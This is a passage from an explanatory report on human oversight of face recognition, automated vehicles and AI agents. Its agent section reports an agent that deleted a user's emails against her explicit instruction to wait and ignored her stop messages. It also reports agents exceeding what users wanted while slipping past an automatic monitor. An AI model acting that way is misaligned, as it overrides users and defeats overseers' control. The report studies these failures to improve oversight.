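Choosing reviewers with different strengths might reduce the overlap in their errors. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did. An examiner and a super-recogniser might therefore share fewer errors than two examiners, although higher agreement can also result from both people being right.

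### Judging together, or after someone else

Two people who discuss a pair of faces do better than one person alone. But Carragher and Hancock report that earlier studies found similar gains when researchers combined the answers of two people who never spoke. Their own participants scored an average of 81.8% alone, and combining two people's ratings by averaging them raised this to 84.9%. Separate answers also leave a record of any disagreement, which a joint answer can hide.

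Much of this benefit may disappear if the second person sees the first one's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw an earlier decision and were told it came from either a computer or a person. The decision swayed their ratings, and the stated source made no difference.

British police procedure allows this kind of influence. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a trained operator confirms a match before passing it to an investigating officer, who reviews it for accuracy. The officer therefore knows that a specialist has already accepted the match. Article 14(5) requires people to verify a match "separately". *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, takes this to mean independently,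 but the article does not expressly forbid showing the second person the first one's answer. VDE expects the planned European standard to include specific requirements for these systems, which could settle whether this is allowed.

The machine's answer has a similar effect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a face recognition system's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still below the system's own 92.3%. The less experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment also did worse with the machine's help than the machine did alone.

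Participants made 774 judgements on the six pairs that the system got wrong. In 138 of these, the participant gave up a correct answer to follow the system. Participants did so in 33% of the judgements they had first called a guess, but in fewer than 7% of those they had called definite.

This result complicates the case for the software lock suggested earlier for radiologists. The participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, yet many still replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They could not look at the photos again by then, and it was reasonable to trust a system they knew to be right 92% of the time. For a two-person check, the software should count each reviewer's first answer, not just record it. It could also hide the similarity scores and show the candidates in random order, although the reviewers would still know that the machine had selected every face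 on the list.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's camera through a face search and passed on Williams's driving licence photo as a lead. Detroit police put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

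The human check failed because it was not independent of the search. The contractor relied on the same poor footage as the software. The software had selected Williams's face for its likeness to the thief's, so his face was likely to stand out in the line-up of six even though the thief was not in it. *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, describes the general pattern, in which a detective builds a line-up around the software's pick and the witness sees a familiar face.

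Article 14(5) would probably have ruled out the contractor as one of the two reviewers, since she had no evident training in comparing faces. Two trained examiners working separately might have rejected Williams, but the examiners in the Australian experiment still got 31% of candidate lists wrong. It would have been more reliable to require evidence other than his face, such as where he was at the time of the theft, because a resemblance cannot distort it. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Under that rule, their evidence in 2020 would not have been enough to arrest him.

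Calling a match "only a lead" does not ensure that anyone looks for other evidence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. In his lawsuit, Osorio says the department's policy already treated matches only as leads, and he accuses the detective of not adequately verifying his identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026, a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

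CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) says police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated candidates from a search as sufficient grounds for arrest. Software could require an officer to enter other evidence before it releases a photo for a line-up, but a supervisor would still have to check what the officer had entered.

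### How often do officers reject a match?

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) summarises a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. UK police ran 291,341 facial recognition searches of recorded images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Staff therefore had to judge the results of about 216,000 searches, but the figures do not show how many candidates they rejected.

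The inspectors did find weaknesses in the checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match required further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches. The inspectors also found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The government had earlier acknowledged this bias in a document accompanying *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of cognitec facevacs dbscan id v55*. It pointed to "long-standing manual safeguards" as protection, but those safeguards depend on the same staff.

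The New York police department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, and CaraComp reports that about a third went ahead without a supervisor's review. A British government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, has a more useful format because it lists alerts and interventions separately. With more data, it could help show how often officers decide not to act. But it records only two alerts among about 10,000 faces at the port of Holyhead between November 2025 and February 2026, and officers intervened after both.

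Police in Western Australia have published results from a five-month trial of live facial recognition cameras, which scanned 1.38 million faces. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports 292 alerts, of which nine were wrong. The police put the error rate at 0.00065% of faces scanned, but for someone the system flags, the relevant figure is the 3.08% of alerts that were wrong.

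CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) reports that a person reviewed every alert. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) quotes a statement in which the police commissioner confirmed that all nine errors led officers to interact with the wrong person. The review therefore stopped none of these errors, though reviewers may have rejected other alerts that the police did not count. Police arrested none of the nine people. Once officers spoke to them, the officers could ask for a name or an identity document instead of relying on the resemblance.

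## Automated vehicles: stopping safely and handing back control

Police officers in Western Australia could correct a wrong face match by asking for a name, because someone standing on a pavement can wait a minute. A car on a motorway travels more than 30 metres every second, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when the software reaches its limits, including where it goes if nobody takes over. Makers of factory machines faced a simpler version of this problem long before automated cars existed.

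### Emergency stops on machines

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors, and the machine coasts to a stop. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, a guide from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, says that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies and category 2 is not.

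Category 1 exists because cutting the power immediately can make things worse. Without power, a heavy saw blade may keep spinning for a long time, although its motor could have braked it in seconds, and an electric gripper may drop what it is holding. Such machines need power and working controls to complete the short sequence of actions that brings them to a safe state. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system to halt "in a safe state" but leaves the provider to work out which kind of stop achieves this.

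Machine builders also do not rely much on the emergency stop button. Nearly all machines must have one, but The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains that it counts only as a "complementary protective measure", a backup for when the main safeguards have failed.

A car at speed is an extreme case of category 1. If it lost all power at 130 km/h, it would keep rolling with nobody steering. To stop the car safely, the software needs sensors, steering and brakes for several more seconds, and one of these may have just failed.

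### The handover under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited them to 60 km/h. The amended text in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raises the limit to 130 km/h and sets out the following sequence.

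1. The system detects that it cannot continue. The reason may be an event it knew about, such as the driver's motorway exit, or a surprise, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. It may also be a technical failure, or a driver who has left the seat.
2. The system asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film on the car's own screen stops. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent.
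3. The system keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow the car down but should not normally stop it.
4. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. This may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes, and otherwise it is the car's own lane. The car then stays there until a person moves it.

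After a severe failure, the system may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately. For an event known in advance, it must issue the takeover request early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never reacts.

A car that travels at speed v for a time t and then brakes at a constant rate a covers a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The distances below assume that the car keeps its speed until the manoeuvre starts.

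| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 seconds, before the request must escalate | 67 m | 144 m |
| Full 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total from request to standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

At the higher speed, a car with a sleeping driver therefore travels more than half a kilometre over about 19 seconds. That is acceptable when the car is approaching a motorway exit, but far too long if a load has just fallen off the lorry in front, so the regulation requires the software to handle emergencies. If only hard braking can prevent a collision, the system must brake or swerve by itself, with full braking force if necessary. The driver is the fallback for problems that develop slowly, in line with Bainbridge's advice that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response.

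The manufacturer must also design the system to monitor whether the driver is available to take over. The system may count the driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it starts the handover. It must also detect whether the driver is attentive, for example by checking that the driver's eyes are on the road, and this affects how easily the driver can take over the steering.

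Drivers can override the system by steering or braking, but the regulation lets the system weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Article 14 has no comparable provision for an overseer whose override would do harm. It also sets no figures like these, which a test laboratory can check on a track before the car is sold.

### What drivers do with the time

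Research on handovers mostly measures takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines this as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a phone or tablet, and less time if the situation was urgent.

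Ten seconds is much longer than the 2.7-second average, but an average is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that most takeover studies report little more than averages, and that much of the research uses simulators, where mistakes injure nobody. It adds that a quick takeover can still be unsafe, because the driver may not yet understand the situation.

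In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds of warning to take over. The drivers with five seconds acted sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) cites an experiment in which drivers who took over in dense traffic came closer to collisions and had more crashes.

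The evidence is mixed on whether drivers who know what is happening around them take over better. In the research that *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) discusses, more aware drivers put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but they did not always begin to control the car sooner, especially in complex situations. Awareness also did not reliably improve their steering and braking afterwards. Mental load and stress were more closely related to how well they drove.

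This exposes a weakness in the availability check. Blinking and head movements show that a driver is awake and in the seat, but a driver absorbed in a difficult email can still pass. The regulation allows the manufacturer to slow the car during the ten seconds, which can make the handover somewhat easier. It is safer to assume that some drivers will take the wheel on time and then drive badly, and the regulation does require emergency braking to stay active after the handover.

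### Rules for cars that need no driver

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, this is Regulation 185 and it covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. A proposed amendment would remove lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 once they have approval under the new rules (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments*, 2026).

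The new rules distinguish between driving features that need a "fallback user" and those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by a vehicle security company, says that a feature that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a controlled, safe state. A feature without a fallback user must be able to bring the vehicle to such a state in every case, because there may be no one on board who can drive.

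The rules put the burden of proof on the manufacturer instead of prescribing each step. It has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and, as UN News (2026) reports, monitor and report on the vehicles' performance on the road. This allows more varied designs than a fixed ten-second limit, but it also makes safety depend more on whether the manufacturer has anticipated the right dangers. Three earlier failures in the United States show how easily a company can miss one.

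### Tempe, 2018: a driver with no warning

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Software was driving the car, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

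| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent and suspends braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up from the centre console |
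| 0.2 | The software sounds its first alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

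Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator that a pause had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision, not if it could only reduce the speed of impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two radar systems might have interfered with each other.

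All this assumed that an attentive person would notice every danger unaided. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash. Vasquez was looking down, as she had been for 34% of the driving time, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that she was streaming a television programme on her phone.

Uber had little reason to assume that its operators would stay attentive. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It found that Uber had no effective countermeasures.

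Many of the remedies were feasible. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also allowed the software to brake hard to reduce the force of a crash, and gradually removed the one-second pause.

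### San Francisco, 2023: a stop that was not the end

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late, ran her over and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman still underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from reports by a law firm and a technical consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate. Koopman advises readers to treat these reports as the version most favourable to Cruise. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly registered a side impact and started a manoeuvre meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". The car dragged the woman about six metres at up to 12 km/h. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving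 again.

The car stopped because one wheel was spinning against the woman's body and the software registered a fault in the wheel's movement. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. One side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

Cruise had assumed that a car blocking a traffic lane is safer at the kerb. This is often true after a breakdown. After a collision, it is true only if the software has located everyone nearby, and crashes tend to leave people in places the sensors cover badly. The technical report acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

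Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the delay. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because they had been criticised for blocking traffic. He also objects to the term "minimal risk condition". The industry defines this as only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and a different action may carry less risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the wording in one table of the new draft UN rules changed in May 2026 from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

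Operational oversight also failed. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, could see and hear what had happened, but nothing indicates that they called the emergency services. A bystander did so two minutes after the crash. Cruise initially classified the event as a minor collision and left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and the company recalled 950 vehicles.

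### San Francisco, 2025: too many cars asking at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. When a Waymo car cannot resolve a situation, it sends a query to remote staff, who answer it, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

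Waymo gave the best available explanation in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and this may have made contact between the cars and staff harder.

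A remote support system for automated cars can fail suddenly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 remote workers support 800 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about 13 arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car send a request every ten minutes. At first, 80 requests arrive per minute, twice as many as the workers can handle. The queue grows until 400 cars, half the fleet, are standing still, each waiting about ten minutes. It then stops growing because the 400 cars still moving send only 40 requests a minute.

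The fallback failed because it depended on cars needing help at different times. Stopping to request help is reasonable when one car cannot resolve a situation, but a single event can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo could have hired enough staff for peak demand, reduced the number of cars on the road when the power failed, or made the software less dependent on confirmation. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company chose to strengthen the software.

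Stalled cars can also block one another. According to the Stanford CIS article, this happened with some Waymo taxis, and staff might have had to move them in a certain order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. In an earthquake or fire, rows of stationary taxis could hold up ambulances. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings told Insurance Journal that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

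In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise's car should have waited for remote approval before moving after a collision, but it did not. In 2025, Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff who could not keep up. A rule that a stopped car must always wait for remote approval would have helped the pedestrian in the Cruise case but worsened the traffic jams in the Waymo case. Designers therefore need different fallbacks for different situations, because a car that has just hit something has a much stronger reason to stay put than one at a dark traffic light.

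### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice for such a moment and they had to take over without warning.

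In the Tempe case, prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that, with only one employee in the car, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen." The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

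Elish's idea fits the distribution of criminal blame well, but the question of control less well. Vasquez could brake or steer at any time, and the NTSB found that she would probably have avoided the crash or softened the impact if she had been watching. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as contributing factors. Her lawyers said the television programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone. On either account she was looking at a screen, unlike a pilot who tries to respond and cannot.

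Vasquez had control in some of the senses that Sterz and colleagues distinguish. She had causal power, and she would have had epistemic access if she had looked up. The weak point was self-control, which a long, uneventful monitoring task wears down in most people. That does not excuse watching a television programme, but it means that Uber could expect some of its operators to stop paying attention, and Uber had the means to notice. An operator who watched the road imperfectly and relied on the alert would have had 0.2 seconds to react. Charging that operator would have matched Elish's description almost exactly.

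Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and withdrew more than 90 test cars from Arizona's roads, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. But only an individual received a criminal record, which is a different kind of burden from a settlement paid by a company. The motoring federation FIA wants lawmakers to prevent a repetition with cars on general sale. It argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

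### Have automatic fallbacks made driving safer?

Three failures are little basis for judging how often automatic fallbacks succeed, and there is good evidence that they prevent harm. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. With the factory emergency braking on, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Volvo's simulations supported this finding. The system that Uber switched off would therefore probably have protected Herzberg better than the human who replaced it. In San Francisco, too, an automatic response to the spinning wheel ended the dragging before any remote worker intervened.

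Crash statistics for driverless taxis are also favourable. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a driver with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction in serious crashes is about 90%. The exact percentages are uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and Waymo analysed its own record, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

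The figures compare Waymo's whole operation with human driving, so they do not separate the benefit of the fallbacks from that of ordinary careful driving. They do weaken the case for putting a safety driver back in every car. A safety driver could have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the woman, as Koopman argues, but safety drivers would have had the same monotonous task as Vasquez over millions of uneventful miles.

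Crash rates also leave out most of what went wrong in December 2025, because a taxi that blocks a fire engine without hitting it does not count as a crash. To judge fallbacks, regulators would need to know how often driverless cars stop in traffic, how long they wait for an answer from remote staff and how often they delay emergency services. Regulators could use the monitoring duty in the new UN rules to ask for these figures.

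## Software agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, files or a web browser. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's products, defines agents by these tools, which let a system run code or send messages as well as answer questions. Given one instruction to tidy an inbox, an agent may open, sort, answer and delete hundreds of messages. As with an automated car, much of this happens before a person has time to react, but an agent has no comparable short list of actions that a regulator could test.

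### Why Article 14(4) fits agents badly

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to an agent only if it is a high-risk system. Ranking job applicants usually makes an agent high-risk and sorting private email usually does not, but a general-purpose agent can do both. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material suggests such uses. Article 14 could therefore cover many agents whose providers never intended them for recruitment or credit scoring.

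Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes control that is hard to establish over agents. Points (a) and (c) require that people can monitor the system and interpret its output, but an agent may work faster than anyone can read, and several agents may work together. Point (d) requires that people can override or reverse an output. People can override a score before it is used, but an agent's output is often an action, such as an email that has already reached its recipient. Point (e) requires a stop function, but designers of an automatic kill switch have to specify in advance which events trigger it, and they can't do this for situations they did not foresee. Restoring an earlier state does not help if the agent has done something irreversible.

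Point (b), on automation bias, is also harder to satisfy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve request after request stop paying close attention. These users must also judge whether each step is safe while wanting the agent to finish their task.

Even a user who read every request could miss some harms. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week most of the declined requests are from students whom the professor has a duty to supervise. In another version, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen colleagues, each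 time for a sensible reason, until the confidential work has spread widely. In both cases, the professor has no single wrong output to override.

Under the proportionality condition in Article 14, a provider could argue that requiring human approval of every step is disproportionate because it would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The provider would then have to show that some other design makes oversight effective.

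### What each design can still prevent

Makers of agents combine several designs, which give people a chance to act at different times.

| Design | When a person can still prevent harm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before the action, if the person reads the request and understands its effects | Harm that builds up over many harmless steps |
| Approval of a plan | Before the work starts, if the plan shows the harmful step | Anything the agent does that was not in the plan |
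| Limits on access | Before the task, by withholding a tool or permission | Misuse of the access that the task requires |
| Undo | After the action, if a copy exists and nobody else has acted on the result | Payments, sent messages and leaked data |
| Stop command | During the task, for the steps still to come | Everything the agent has already done |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers match the safeguard to the type of action. Payments, deletions, permission changes, messages to outsiders and password handling each need an explicit rule, and high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval.

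Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has an auto mode in which only some actions are checked before they run. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check. Programmers can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, are checked first. A programmer can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which it can do little damage. This is safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

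### How often users approve and interrupt

Claude Code used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But many users had also stopped reviewing requests. At some point, 62% had switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. Users looked harder at plans, rejecting 39% of them.

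In Anthropic's earlier study, from February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

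The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see every safeguard its customers had added. Almost half of the actions were for software engineering, so the figures may not hold for agents that handle email or money.

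### Is less approval weaker oversight?

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as active monitoring and argues that overseers need not approve every action if they can intervene when it matters. In the terms used earlier, these users move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Whether this weakens oversight depends on how much the approvals achieved and how much of that the interruptions can replace.

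The approvals seem to have achieved little. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

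The testers refused only six commands that the automatic check would have let through. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone. People might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment, but they would have to be several times more careful to close the gap.

The automatic check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test that Anthropic describes, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent exceeded what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to a deletion on a shared server. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review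 with the check in high-stakes systems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant approval requests do not work, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. A provider of a high-risk agent could not rely on such a check alone, even if it caught more errors than people do, because Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system. But the provider could use the check to choose which actions a person reviews, much as the Swedish screening trial used a risk score to select mammograms for a second radiologist.

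Interruptions are a doubtful replacement for approvals. When Anthropic classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Other users interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Part of the increase in interruptions also arises because users who approve everything automatically can stop the agent only by interrupting it, whereas those who approve each action can refuse a request.

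People who pay close attention can still miss what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents on tasks with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. It is therefore still unknown how much harm experienced users prevent by interrupting agents.

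Fewer approvals and more interruptions are probably an improvement when work can be undone, because the approvals caught so little and a late correction still helps. But the change weakens oversight of irreversible actions unless something else stops them first. An agent can, for example, send a payment before a user has time to read what it is doing.

It would be better to require human approval only for irreversible actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask for approval eight times, and a person might well read all eight requests. An email agent would ask far more often, since every message it sends is irreversible. The software would also have to recognise which actions cannot be undone. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgement when they face fewer, larger decisions, although they may reject a plan because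 it is inefficient rather than unsafe.

### The inbox that an agent deleted

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, without asking her. People run OpenClaw on their own computers and control it through chat messages. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected it to her real one.

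In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) attributes the failure to the size of the real inbox and mentions "compaction effects". An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses earlier parts of a long conversation, which is called compaction. Yue's instruction to wait probably got lost in that step. She admitted to a "rookie mistake".

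Yue saw the deletions on her phone and told the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on. PC Gamer describes screenshots in which she first wrote "do not do that", then tried several longer messages containing the word "stop". Another user told her that "stop" by itself would have worked. PC Gamer found it odd that she had not tried this and did not rule out that the episode was staged, but OpenClaw's documents support the other user's explanation.

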